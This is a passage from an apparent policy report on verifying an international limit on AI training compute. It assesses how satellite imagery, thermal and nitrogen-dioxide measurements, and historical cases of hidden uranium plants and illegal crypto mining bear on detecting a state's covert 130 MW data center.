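| Size of one pixel | 30 cm from the best commercial satellites, 10 m from free ones | 3.5 m from HotSat-2, 100 m from Landsat | About 3.5 by 5.5 km |
| How often | About daily if someone orders it; every 5 days for free images | Every 8 days from the two Landsat satellites; HotSat-2 on order | Daily; hourly in daylight over parts of Asia and North America |
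| What it can show | Buildings, cooling equipment, generators, substations | Which equipment is warm and so probably running | Exhaust from generators on the site |
| What it can't show | Whether the computers are running | How much power they use, or for what | Anything about a site that runs on grid power |

Clouds block all three.

### Recognizing a data center in an ordinary picture

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together set a modern AI data center apart from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists finds that an analyst can recognize such features if each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimeters. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably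 a warehouse.

Some data centers lack one or more of these features. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and often in China, the substation is in its own building. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as computers use more power in the same space.

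Pictures are most useful while a site is under construction, because the changes are large and take months. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of a 100 MW data center that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A free satellite image from the day before confirmed this, showing the outline of the site and the beginnings of a road. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved the first phase to December 2026.

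So satellites can expose a false claim about a known site, even one smaller than the 130 MW hidden site. Finding a site that nobody has announced is harder. A picture of the Ajman land from May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, but nothing that pointed to a data center. A verifier who had noticed the yards would have had to keep checking new pictures until the cooling equipment arrived.

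A verifier would probably have time to do that. Thirteen months after the announcement, workers at Ajman were still finishing the roof. Free images are often enough to date such work. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* used them to measure how green the land was from 2020 to 2025, and construction left a detectable break in the record at nineteen sites. But a state that moves its computers into an existing building skips most of the construction, as xAI did openly when it took over a former appliance factory in Memphis.

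### Estimating power by counting fans

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, which has to be large enough to remove the computers' heat. An analyst identifies the type of equipment, counts the units, and measures their fans and floor area. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into the heat that one unit can remove. Epoch AI multiplies this by the number of units to get the total cooling capacity. It then divides by a factor that makes a small allowance for heat from power supplies and lights, which gives the power of the computing equipment.

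One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW.

Each of those towers removes about 30 MW, so the hidden site would need five. It might instead use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes with many small fans on top. A large chiller typically removes 1.4 MW, so the site would need more than 90. Either kind of equipment would be easy to spot in a good image if it stood in the open.

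Similar-looking equipment can differ a good deal in capacity. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true figure could be between half and twice the estimate. Errors have been smaller in practice. Epoch AI's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, and it now expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. For a site estimated at 130 MW, that means a range of 93 to 182 MW. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model partly to fit the sites it used for checking, so errors may be larger at other sites.

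Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Even a correct count gives only the site's capacity, not how much power it is using, because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, a picture doesn't show how fast the fans are turning.

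Epoch AI's catalog covered only 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, according to 404 Media. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

Epoch AI usually starts from public reports and then uses satellite images to locate and study the site, so the 46% figure isn't the chance that a hidden site would be in the catalog. For example, it read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, looked there for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. It sometimes finds a site by chance. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, its researchers came across two more data centers, belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, but all three were in the same business park.

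Public images can also be old. Epoch AI has five high-resolution images of the Omaha site, and the latest dates from May 13. A training run of several months could have started and finished since then. An intelligence agency with its own satellites could take images far more often, at least of places it already suspected.

### Searching a whole country

An analyst looking for a hidden site may have no announcement to start from. High-resolution images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even at the lowest price, covering China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost about $144 million. A state could afford this, and could avoid most of the expense by using free images to rule out farmland, forest and desert, but far too many buildings would remain for people to examine one by one.

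In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested whether a computer program could classify satellite images by whether they showed a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every data center above 10 MW but missed all four below that size, which drew 3.2 MW, 1.2 MW, 0.5 MW and 0.5 MW. Their 10 MW figure for reliable detection comes from this test.

Four misses prove little, because a program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The test also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program could begin to fail anywhere in that range.

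A perfect score on the larger sites needs similar caution. A program that finds only 86% of such sites would, for example, still find 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. No owner in Clymer's test had tried to hide anything, so the test measures how well a program recognizes ordinary data centers. A state hiding a run would have strong reason to disguise its site.

For physical reasons, smaller sites should nevertheless become harder to detect somewhere near 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore unusual. At 1 MW, the site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel.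 At 0.1 MW, it fits in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

This argument is weaker for a data center inside a large factory, where cooling towers are expected. At 130 MW, the amount of cooling equipment could still look suspicious, but an analyst would need to know how much that kind of factory normally has.

False alarms also limit a search. If a country has 200,000 large industrial and commercial buildings and a detection program wrongly flags 1% of them, analysts will have 2,000 false leads to check. Programs that look for heavy industry in satellite images have misclassified rock formations as steelworks. Scher and Thiergart think analysts are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers by satellite, so some leads will remain doubtful however good the images are.

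### What a thermal image measures

Thermal images can help show whether equipment is running, which ordinary pictures leave open. SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 meters per pixel. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, reports that the image showed heat at the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. The image was probably about two years old when released, because SatVu's first satellite had failed in December 2023. The company's next satellite, HotSat-2, went into orbit on March 30, 2026.

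Heat alone can't show that a site is training AI. The computers at Rockdale mine bitcoin, but an AI data center of the same size would also have warm chillers and transformers. An analyst could conclude from the heat that the site was using a lot of electricity, but would need other evidence to determine what the electricity was for.

Detection depends heavily on pixel size. On Landsat, the American satellites whose images are free, each thermal pixel covers 100 by 100 meters, or 10,000 square meters. A 10 MW data center of 2,000 square meters would fill only a fifth of a pixel. If the whole building were 10°C warmer than the ground around it, the pixel's average would rise by about 2°C. An ordinary dark roof in the sun can easily be 20°C warmer than nearby grass, and Landsat usually passes at about ten in the morning, after the sun has heated the roofs.

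With the same power per square meter, the hidden site would cover about 26,000 square meters. That is two or three Landsat pixels but more than 2,000 HotSat-2 pixels, enough to distinguish a row of chillers from the roof beside it. The thermal cameras used to count xAI's turbines were on aircraft, much closer than a satellite, and recorded far hotter exhaust.

The blogger Masley describes how sunlight can mislead people who use satellite temperature data, in a critique of a paper that claimed data centers heat the land around them. The paper used satellite measurements of surface temperature, which is roughly how hot the surface would feel to the touch. Masley argues that the data centers showed up as hot because they are buildings warmed by the sun, and that the land beside them had not warmed.

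An analyst can't calculate a site's power use from a thermal image either. Most of the heat leaves in warm air or water vapor, which these sensors hardly register. If the hidden site's entire roof were 10°C warmer than normal, it would radiate about 1.6 MW more, just over 1% of the site's 130 MW. With good insulation the roof might hardly warm, so the chillers and transformers are better places to look.

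The best time to look for heat is at night, when the sun's effect has faded. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. An office building or a shop would cool down after closing time. A verifier would need images from several different hours to see this difference. Lagonsin reports that SatVu plans a group of satellites that could visit a site up to 20 times a day. But cold stores, and factories that work through the night, could show the same steady temperature as a data center.

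It is still unclear how often analysts would draw the wrong conclusion about a data center from thermal images. The Federation of American Scientists expects HotSat-2 to be able to see useful features, but treats the method as a subject for future research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining infrared images with inspections of suspect sites, which is a sensible approach for now.

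### Whether exhaust gases would give the site away

A data center that runs on grid power has no exhaust, except when it tests its backup generators. If the hidden site makes its own power from gas or diesel, the generators produce nitrogen oxides, because nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine at high temperatures. Much of this soon becomes nitrogen dioxide, which absorbs blue and violet light, and satellites can measure that absorption. The gas usually lasts only a few hours in daylight, so it doesn't travel far from its source.

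Carbon dioxide lasts much longer and is already everywhere in the air. The site would emit about 570,000 tonnes of it a year by burning gas. Satellites have measured carbon dioxide from individual power stations, but mostly from large coal plants that emit many times as much.

The main European instrument for nitrogen dioxide, TROPOMI, has pixels that each cover about 3.5 by 5.5 kilometers, so one pixel can contain the hidden site, a motorway and a small town. Researchers combine months of its data with wind records to separate a steady source from the background. In 2019, Steffen Beirle and colleagues estimated that this method could detect a single source emitting as little as about 400 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, or about 110 kilograms an hour in ideal conditions.

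Daniel Varon and colleagues showed in 2024 that Landsat and the European Sentinel-2 satellites can also record nitrogen dioxide plumes, with pixels of 10 to 60 meters, fine enough to trace a plume to one plant. They estimated that the satellites can detect sources emitting as little as about 500 kilograms an hour, but only over bright, even ground such as desert.

The table applies standard American emission factors to a 130 MW site.

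| Generators | Nitrogen oxides per hour | Could a satellite pick them out? |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel sets without exhaust treatment | About 800 kg | Probably, with clear skies and few other sources nearby |
| Gas turbines without pollution controls | About 180 kg | Only in nearly ideal conditions |
| Gas turbines with low-emission burners | About 55 kg | No |
| Gas turbines with catalysts in the exhaust | About 5 kg | No |

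A verifier therefore shouldn't expect to see nitrogen dioxide from a modern gas plant of this size. There seems to be no published case of a satellite finding a previously unknown plant of this kind this way. The plants Varon and colleagues studied included one in Riyadh more than ten times as large.

The nearest thing to a detection comes from Memphis. TIME reported in August 2025 that University of Tennessee researchers had used satellite data to find that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near xAI's data center had risen by 79% since before xAI arrived. But xAI's turbines had a capacity of about 420 MW, more than three times what the hidden site needs, and the researchers knew where to look. Peak levels also depend heavily on the weather, and the area has a refinery, a steelworks and a large gas power station. The result is consistent with pollution from the turbines but wouldn't have led anyone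 to them.

Some satellite-based emissions figures are estimated from ordinary pictures rather than gas measurements. Google Cloud, for example, describes a model for mapping carbon pollution that learns from Sentinel-2 pictures, each centered on a power plant. A verifier would have to find the plant before using the model.

### Sites underground or on the seabed

A data center built underground or underwater has no roof for a satellite to photograph. It still has to get rid of its heat, and people have to build and maintain it.

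For an underground site, heat is the larger problem. Removing 130 MW with air that warms by 15°C would take about 7,200 cubic meters of air a second. A large mine's ventilation typically moves something like 500 to 1,000, so the heat would more likely leave in water. Cooling towers on the surface would look much like any others, though an analyst might wonder what they were cooling. Water released into a river or lake could show up as a warm patch in a thermal image. If the site warmed the water by 5°C, the outflow would be about 6 cubic meters a second, as much as a small river.

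Digging the space would also be hard to miss. A hall of 26,000 square meters, 10 meters high, means removing 260,000 cubic meters of solid rock. Rock takes up about 50% more space once broken, so this would fill some 26,000 large trucks. But a working mine routinely moves that much rock, and an abandoned one may already have the space. Teague and colleagues take underground sites more seriously than underwater ones because the work can pass for mining or civil construction and technicians can reach the machines easily.

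Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction. These include seismic sensors that pick up vibrations from drilling and blasting. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how small a site these methods could find, because the owner may be able to suppress the signals.

Existing underwater data centers are small. The one Microsoft sank off Orkney in 2018 used 240 kW. A wind-powered one near Shanghai, which is only partly underwater, was running at 2.3 MW in May. Teague and colleagues estimate that, with their higher allowance for power, a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 150 to 200 MW and consist of 75 to 100 sealed pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

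Such a cluster would rarely warm the surface enough for a satellite to detect, because currents keep bringing in cool water. In the paper's most demanding case, 200 MW of heat goes into a layer of water 10 meters deep and 100 meters wide. If the current is faster than 0.17 meters a second, as most coastal currents are, the water warms by less than 0.3°C. The sea surface naturally varies by that much. For the hidden site's 130 MW, a current of 0.11 meters a second would keep the warming below 0.3°C. But in a calm lake, 150 MW could raise the surface temperature by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes.

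Thermal satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant produces about 5,900 MW and releases its water at the surface. Sharper images from HotSat-2 wouldn't help much, because the satellite lacks the infrared channels used to measure sea temperature accurately. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the cluster's transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, and the microphones would probably have to be in the other state's territorial waters.

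Building the cluster would be much easier to see. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy cables that carry power. Most cable ships broadcast their position, and radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, can find a ship that has switched off its transmitter. The pods would have to come from a shipyard that can make pressure vessels, and Teague and colleagues assume only 20 to 30 such shipyards exist.

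Ships would have to return repeatedly for repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 H100s would have one every half hour. Many need only a restart, but others need a technician to clean or replace a part, and nobody can do that inside a sealed pod on the seabed. The owner could instead install many spare chips and connections, but this would be very expensive and lengthen the schedule.

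Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is an unlikely place for a covert run. That seems right, though a cluster already there when an agreement began would be much harder to find. Detection would depend on satellite images of the cable-laying, taken before anyone was checking for violations. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring each party to declare its existing submarine power cables and what they supply.

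## Testing the judgement against loads that were hidden before

Governments and private owners have tried to hide large users of electricity before. From the 1940s on, several states secretly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, at first in plants that used as much power as a large city. More recently, people have mined cryptocurrency illegally, with computers that run day and night like those in a data center. These cases are imperfect models for a covert training run, but they show what outsiders noticed and how long it took them.

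### How the CIA measured the power supply of Soviet uranium plants

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope U-235, while a uranium bomb typically needs about 90%. Early American and Soviet plants raised this share mainly by gaseous diffusion. Compressors pushed a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the slightly lighter U-235 passed through a little more easily. Each barrier made so little difference that a plant needed thousands of stages, with compressors running continuously. Anyone who knew how much electricity a plant used could therefore estimate how much uranium it enriched.

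Lowenhaupt, in *The Decryption of a Picture*, describes how the CIA did this for the Urals, where the Soviet Union had several nuclear plants. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, an adviser who had once controlled power flows for the Boston Edison Company, showed Lowenhaupt a photograph of the Urals grid's control room in *Ogonëk*, a Soviet magazine. A diagram of power stations, substations and lines covered one wall, but the censor had taped over the names and meters.

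Reeves first recognized a hydroelectric station near Perm, because he had seen the layout of its lines in a Soviet trade journal. He knew from other publications that two 220 kV lines ran from there to a substation near Sverdlovsk, so he could identify that substation too and work outwards from it. A British delegation had counted five generators at one power station and eight at another. The diagram had five dots where he expected the first station and eight where he expected the second.

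Another clue came from a Soviet book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals. It described a 102-mile line from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway on a map and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the diffusion plant. He also used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, and balloon photographs that showed where power lines cut through the forest.

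In April 1959 he estimated that the diffusion plant was receiving 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. He put the plutonium reactor site at Kyshtym at 150 MW, give or take 30%, and an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura at up to 100 MW. Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites. The pictures showed that his figure for the diffusion plant was only about 10% too high.

This is the best historical evidence that an outsider can measure a state's hidden load without its cooperation, but it is weaker evidence that an outsider can find one, because the CIA already knew or suspected where the nuclear sites were. It had learned this partly by tracing German scientists who worked for the Soviet program, as Lowenhaupt explains in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*. Reeves had to work out how much power reached the sites. The complex near Nizhnyaya Tura turned out to make and store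 nuclear weapons, which its power supply alone could not have shown.

The method was also slow. According to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, construction of the main plants began in 1946–47, in closed towns that Soviet maps left out. Reeves produced his estimate about twelve years after that. An eight-month covert training run would have ended long before such an estimate was ready.

A modern verifier could work much faster. In 1949 the CIA had no safe way to photograph the Urals. *Mission to Birch Woods* describes a proposal to fly a bomber there from Iran and ditch it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea, but the US secretary of state refused to allow it. Satellites now routinely photograph the same power lines. But the grid has also grown, and a 130 MW load is much smaller than the one Reeves measured so well. His 15% margin of error at the diffusion plant was 150 MW either way, so he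 could have missed a 130 MW site entirely if it had been inside the plant's fence.

### Oak Ridge and Tarmiya

The United States also built secret enrichment plants during the Second World War, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Construction began in early 1943 on about 24,000 hectares, and a town of some 75,000 people grew up beside the plants. The Army chose the area partly for its hydroelectric power. By September 1945 the site was drawing about 300 MW, more than twice the load of the hidden site. It also had its own power station of roughly 240 MW, so it combined grid power with on-site generation, much as some data center owners do now.

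There is no sign that Germany or Japan discovered what Oak Ridge was for. The Soviet Union learned about it from human sources. One was George Koval, an agent of Soviet military intelligence, who arrived there in 1944 after the US Army drafted him and sent him to work on the project. The public found out on August 6, 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

The United States hid 300 MW from its enemies for more than two years. That is a reason for caution, but 300 MW was only about 1% of American electricity, and Germany had no satellites or other practical way to photograph Tennessee. A modern state couldn't build a new town, a power station and several huge factories on empty land without other governments noticing. It could more easily hide their purpose, as the United States hid the purpose of the Tennessee site from most of the people who worked there.

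In the 1980s Iraq secretly adopted one of Oak Ridge's wartime methods, which separates uranium with large electromagnets and uses a great deal of power. David Kay, who led some of the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, later wrote that the plant at Tarmiya had no visible electricity supply. An underground cable brought its power from a 150 MW substation several kilometers away. Western intelligence had not recognized the site's purpose before the war.

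Iraq had installed only a small part of the machinery by then, so the plant was using much less than 150 MW. Still, the case shows that satellites don't always reveal the power supply of a site designed for a large load. The substation was visible, which suggests that a verifier should check what each large substation supplies, as well as look for suspicious buildings with power lines.

### Why electricity stopped giving enrichment plants away

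Gas centrifuges later replaced diffusion. A centrifuge spins the uranium gas very fast, so the heavier molecules move towards the wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the middle. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes much better than a diffusion barrier does, so the plant needs far fewer steps and much less pumping.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU and a modern centrifuge about 50, a fiftyfold reduction.

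| Enrichment work in a year | Power needed with diffusion | Power needed with modern centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million SWU, about what 1,000 MW of diffusion can do | 1,000 MW | 20 MW |
| 5,000 SWU, roughly enough for one bomb | 1.4 MW | 0.03 MW |

Nobody would build a diffusion plant as small as the one in the bottom row, because even a small output needs thousands of stages, but a small centrifuge plant is practical. Older centrifuges use several times as much power as modern ones, and the building needs ventilation and cooling. Even so, a plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year could still use less electricity than a supermarket.

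The Soviet Union began installing centrifuges at Verkh Neyvinsk in the 1960s. American intelligence appears to have missed the change for many years, even though it knew the site and had measured its power supply. The large power lines were still there, but they no longer indicated how much uranium the plant could enrich.

Iran later built two centrifuge plants in secret, and outsiders discovered both without measuring their electricity use. It started building the first, near Natanz, around 2000. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, revealed the site at a press conference in Washington. Many analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence agency supplied the information. Satellite images published that December showed large underground halls under construction. When international inspectors visited in February 2003, Iran had not yet installed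 centrifuges in those halls.

The second plant, Fordow, is inside a mountain near Qom. American, British and French intelligence agencies had watched the site for several years before the three countries' leaders revealed it on September 25, 2009. Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about it four days earlier, apparently after learning that foreign governments knew. Enrichment there began only at the end of 2011. Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, which would probably need no more than a megawatt or so, including ventilation and cooling, so a search for unusual electricity use would have been hopeless.

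These cases fit a wider pattern. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA identifies suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, which he considers irreplaceable. The IAEA's early system concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, which led governments to give the inspectors more powers.

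Baker knows of no major failure of the stronger system that followed, but states have hardly tested it. The lesson for a compute cap is that inspecting declared data centers, however carefully, doesn't reveal undeclared ones. Baker also points out that an intelligence agency's accusation may not convince other countries by itself, so inspectors need the right to visit suspected sites.

Large AI training runs still need a lot of electricity, but better algorithms could reduce that need, as the centrifuge did for uranium enrichment. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall fiftyfold in about three and a half years. The comparison holds only for a state that wants to reach a fixed level of ability, because a state that wants to build the strongest model it can will probably use the better algorithms on just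 as many chips.

Natanz and Fordow each took years to build, and outsiders exposed both during construction. Iran also had to make or smuggle thousands of specialized machines. A state that already owns 100,000 AI chips and a suitable building would give outsiders much less time to detect its project.

### Illegal mining in China, Iran and Malaysia

Bitcoin miners earn money by running specialized computers that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle. Many countries restrict mining or have trouble with miners who steal power. In the table, the electricity figures for China and Malaysia are rough calculations because neither country publishes a reliable total.

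| | China | Iran | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal load | About 1,500–2,400 MW in September 2021 | 1,400–2,400 MW, depending on the estimate | Roughly 180 MW |
| Number of sites | No national count | No national count; 1,620 closed by January 2021 | 14,489 found from 2020 to 2025 |
| Usual size of a site | Small | About 30–150 kW | About 50–90 kW |
| Main ways of finding them | Internet traffic, electricity checks | Tips, voltage problems, unusual electricity use | Meter checks, heat, noise, complaints |
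| Latest figures | About 14% of world mining in late 2025 | 7,556 machines seized, reported in August 2026 | 75,578 machines seized from 2022 to May 2026 |

China was the largest Bitcoin mining country when it cracked down in mid-2021. Its share of the world's mining power fell to zero in July and August, but in September its miners were back at 30.47 exahashes per second, according to Forkast. An exahash is a billion billion attempts at the mining puzzle. At 50 to 80 joules per trillion attempts, a reasonable range for machines of the time, that rate takes about 1,500 to 2,400 MW. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that by January 2022 China had 21.11% of world mining, second only to the United States. Reuters later reported an estimate of about 14% for October 2025.

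Mining in China probably never dropped to zero. The Cambridge researchers get miners' locations from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the income. Miners probably routed their connections through other countries until they thought it was safe to stop, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban* reports that the Cambridge team also found miners using off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites.

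China has full access to its own utilities, yet it still had illegal cryptocurrency mining that together drew more than ten times as much power as the hidden site. This mining was only about 0.2% of China's electricity use, and outsiders estimated it from internet connections, not from power data. Chinese officials also used internet traffic. In late 2021, Jiangsu province reported about 4,500 internet addresses connected with mining that used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 11 MW. Miners have to go online to be paid, but a covert training run needs no outside connection.

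Iran has the best figures for individual sites. Mining is legal there with a license, but subsidized electricity attracts many people who don't have one. In 2021 the government said that 85% of mining was unlicensed, and it used spies to find the machines (Fortune, 2021). Earlier that year, according to Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000*, the authorities had closed 1,620 illegal operations that together used 250 MW, or about 154 kW each. More recent finds were often smaller. WANA, an Iranian news agency, describes 104 farms in Tehran Province with a total of 3,359 kW, or about 32 kW each.

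When Iran lost its internet connection during the war with Israel in June 2025, its electricity use fell by 2,400 MW, which gave it a way to measure the total load from illegal crypto mining. Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025) reports that the national grid company, Tavanir, attributed the fall to more than 900,000 illegal machines going offline. That is about 2.7 kW per machine, which is plausible for mining equipment. But the war also closed offices and factories, so mining was probably responsible for only part of the fall.

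Other official estimates are lower. A Tavanir official had earlier estimated that 700,000 illegal machines were using around 2,000 MW, and WANA gives a total of 427,000 active machines using 1,400 MW. Even Iranian officials, who control the grid, disagree by about 1,000 MW, nearly eight times the load of the hidden site. A foreign verifier who relied on such totals could not tell whether one more site existed.

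Finding individual machines takes local information. In the southern city of Ahvaz, neighbors complained about low voltage, and the power company found 108 machines in an abandoned factory. Tavanir offers rewards of up to about $2,300 for tips, and officials were still relying on rewards this June, according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026). A licensed miner told Naharnet (2024) that some owners have responded by dividing their machines among several rented apartments.

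Enforcement has not ended illegal mining. *İran polisi* (Odoğlu, 2026) reports that police recently seized another 7,556 machines. At 2.7 kW each, they would use about 20 MW, or 1% of a 2,000 MW total. The Russian news agency Prime reports that on December 2, Iran's parliament approved an article under which illegal miners would lose their equipment and pay two to four times the value of the energy they used.

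In Malaysia, cryptocurrency miners mostly steal electricity by tampering with the meter or tapping the supply cable before it reaches the meter. *RM5bil lost to power theft* (Khoo and Yunus) reports that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 14,489 such premises between 2020 and 2025 and lost RM5.14 billion, about $1.2 billion. The losses are now about RM700 million a year, according to the deputy energy minister in Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). At a typical price of RM0.45 per kilowatt-hour, that is an average load of about 180 MW.

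All the illegal miners in Malaysia together may thus use only slightly more power than the single hidden site would. Weeks, Chan and Ismail report in *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid* that the police search for them with heat-sensing drones and handheld meters. Neighbors have also complained of strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings played to cover the sound of the machines. Tenaga Nasional looks for sudden rises in demand and is testing meters on local transformers, which could show in which neighborhoods power is being stolen.

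Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 per raid, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). At 2 to 3.5 kW each, those machines could have used 150 to 265 MW. The police have therefore removed about as much equipment as current losses imply is still running, and the theft continues. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) reports 629 arrests, few enough that many miners may consider the risk worth taking.

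Reports of raids rarely mention how long a mine had been running, but one case allows a rough estimate. In January, police in the state of Perlis seized 259 machines at seven premises after people reported power failures. The Sun Daily's *Police bust illegal bitcoin mining, seize RM958,000 in equipment* (2026) puts the stolen electricity at RM15.55 million. Even if each machine drew 3.5 kW, they would have needed about four years to use that much. The utility's estimate may be too high, or the owners may once have had more machines. Still, these sites probably operated for years in a country whose utility was looking for illegal mines.

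### What miners can and can't teach a verifier

A miner resembles a company hiding a training run from its own government. The utility, the police and the neighbors all want to find the site, and most miners have no official protection. These conditions favor detection, yet many mines last long enough to make a profit. A foreign verifier looking for a state's own run should expect far fewer tips and complaints than the Malaysian police receive.

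Rewards for whistleblowers would also have to be much larger than they are for financial crimes. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying people who report secret AI projects, and cite an American program that pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalties. But someone who exposes a state project risks prison or worse, and can't be sure of reaching a foreign verifier.

Miners' finances also differ from those of a covert run. A mining machine earns money from its first day, so an owner who loses it after a year may still have made a profit. A half-finished training run may be worth very little, so the state has to judge whether the site will stay hidden until the run ends, and even a moderate chance of discovery could deter it.

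The technical difference matters most. Each mining machine works alone and needs only a slow internet connection, so an owner can put ten in one apartment and ten in another. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results over very fast links, so they are much harder to spread across small sites. If the hidden site's 130 MW were split into units of 75 kW, which is in the middle of the range for a Malaysian mine, the state would need more than 1,700 premises with about 58 H100s in each.

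Legal cryptocurrency miners have also resisted attempts to measure their power use. In February 2024, after a lawsuit, a federal judge in Texas blocked a US Energy Information Administration survey of 82 mining companies within weeks of its launch. The agency had obtained emergency approval for the survey because it feared that mining could strain the grid. The companies objected to the cost and to revealing commercial information, though they were not hiding their sites. A country that joins a compute agreement would therefore need clear legal authority to collect companies' power data before promising it to anyone else.

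### Large single loads and many small ones

Large mines do exist. In 2021 Iranian police found 7,000 machines in an abandoned factory in Tehran, according to Forkast's *Iran seizes record haul of 7,000 crypto mining machines*. If all of them were running at 2 to 3.5 kW each, they used 14 to 25 MW, at least as much as the smallest hidden data center that satellites reliably find. The find was a record at the time, and nearly all the others were far smaller. Owners may avoid building large mines because they are easy to find, or large mines may have better protection. Some in Iran reportedly belong to companies connected with the armed forces.

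No known illegal cryptocurrency mine approaches 130 MW, which is far more than a thief could take from a street cable. A company acting without its government's help would therefore struggle to hide a 130 MW load at one site on the grid. Dividing the load would help it escape the utility's notice but would force it to train across many sites.

The record is less reassuring for states. Oak Ridge and the Soviet plants show that a government can run loads of hundreds of megawatts for years while its rivals know little about them. Rivals eventually learned of these plants, usually from people or construction, and power data then helped show how large they were. A verifier today has far better images, so detection might take months instead of years. But a covert run may need only eight months of power, and in no historical case have outsiders found a state's unknown site that quickly from electricity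 alone.

The record also contains only the loads that somebody eventually found or a government admitted to. If a state has hidden a large load successfully, that load is missing from the record, which makes detection look more reliable than it is. The bias is probably smaller for sites of hundreds of megawatts, which leave behind large buildings and thousands of former workers, than for a cryptocurrency mine in an empty shop that closes before anyone checks the meter.

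## Combining weak evidence into a case for inspection

Nearly every sign of a hidden data center has an innocent explanation, so a verifier will rarely have proof that a building houses a covert run. It can still combine several weak signs to decide which buildings to inspect. The result depends heavily on whether the signs are independent, meaning that a mistake in one test doesn't make a mistake in another more likely.

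### Narrowing 20,000 sites to about ten

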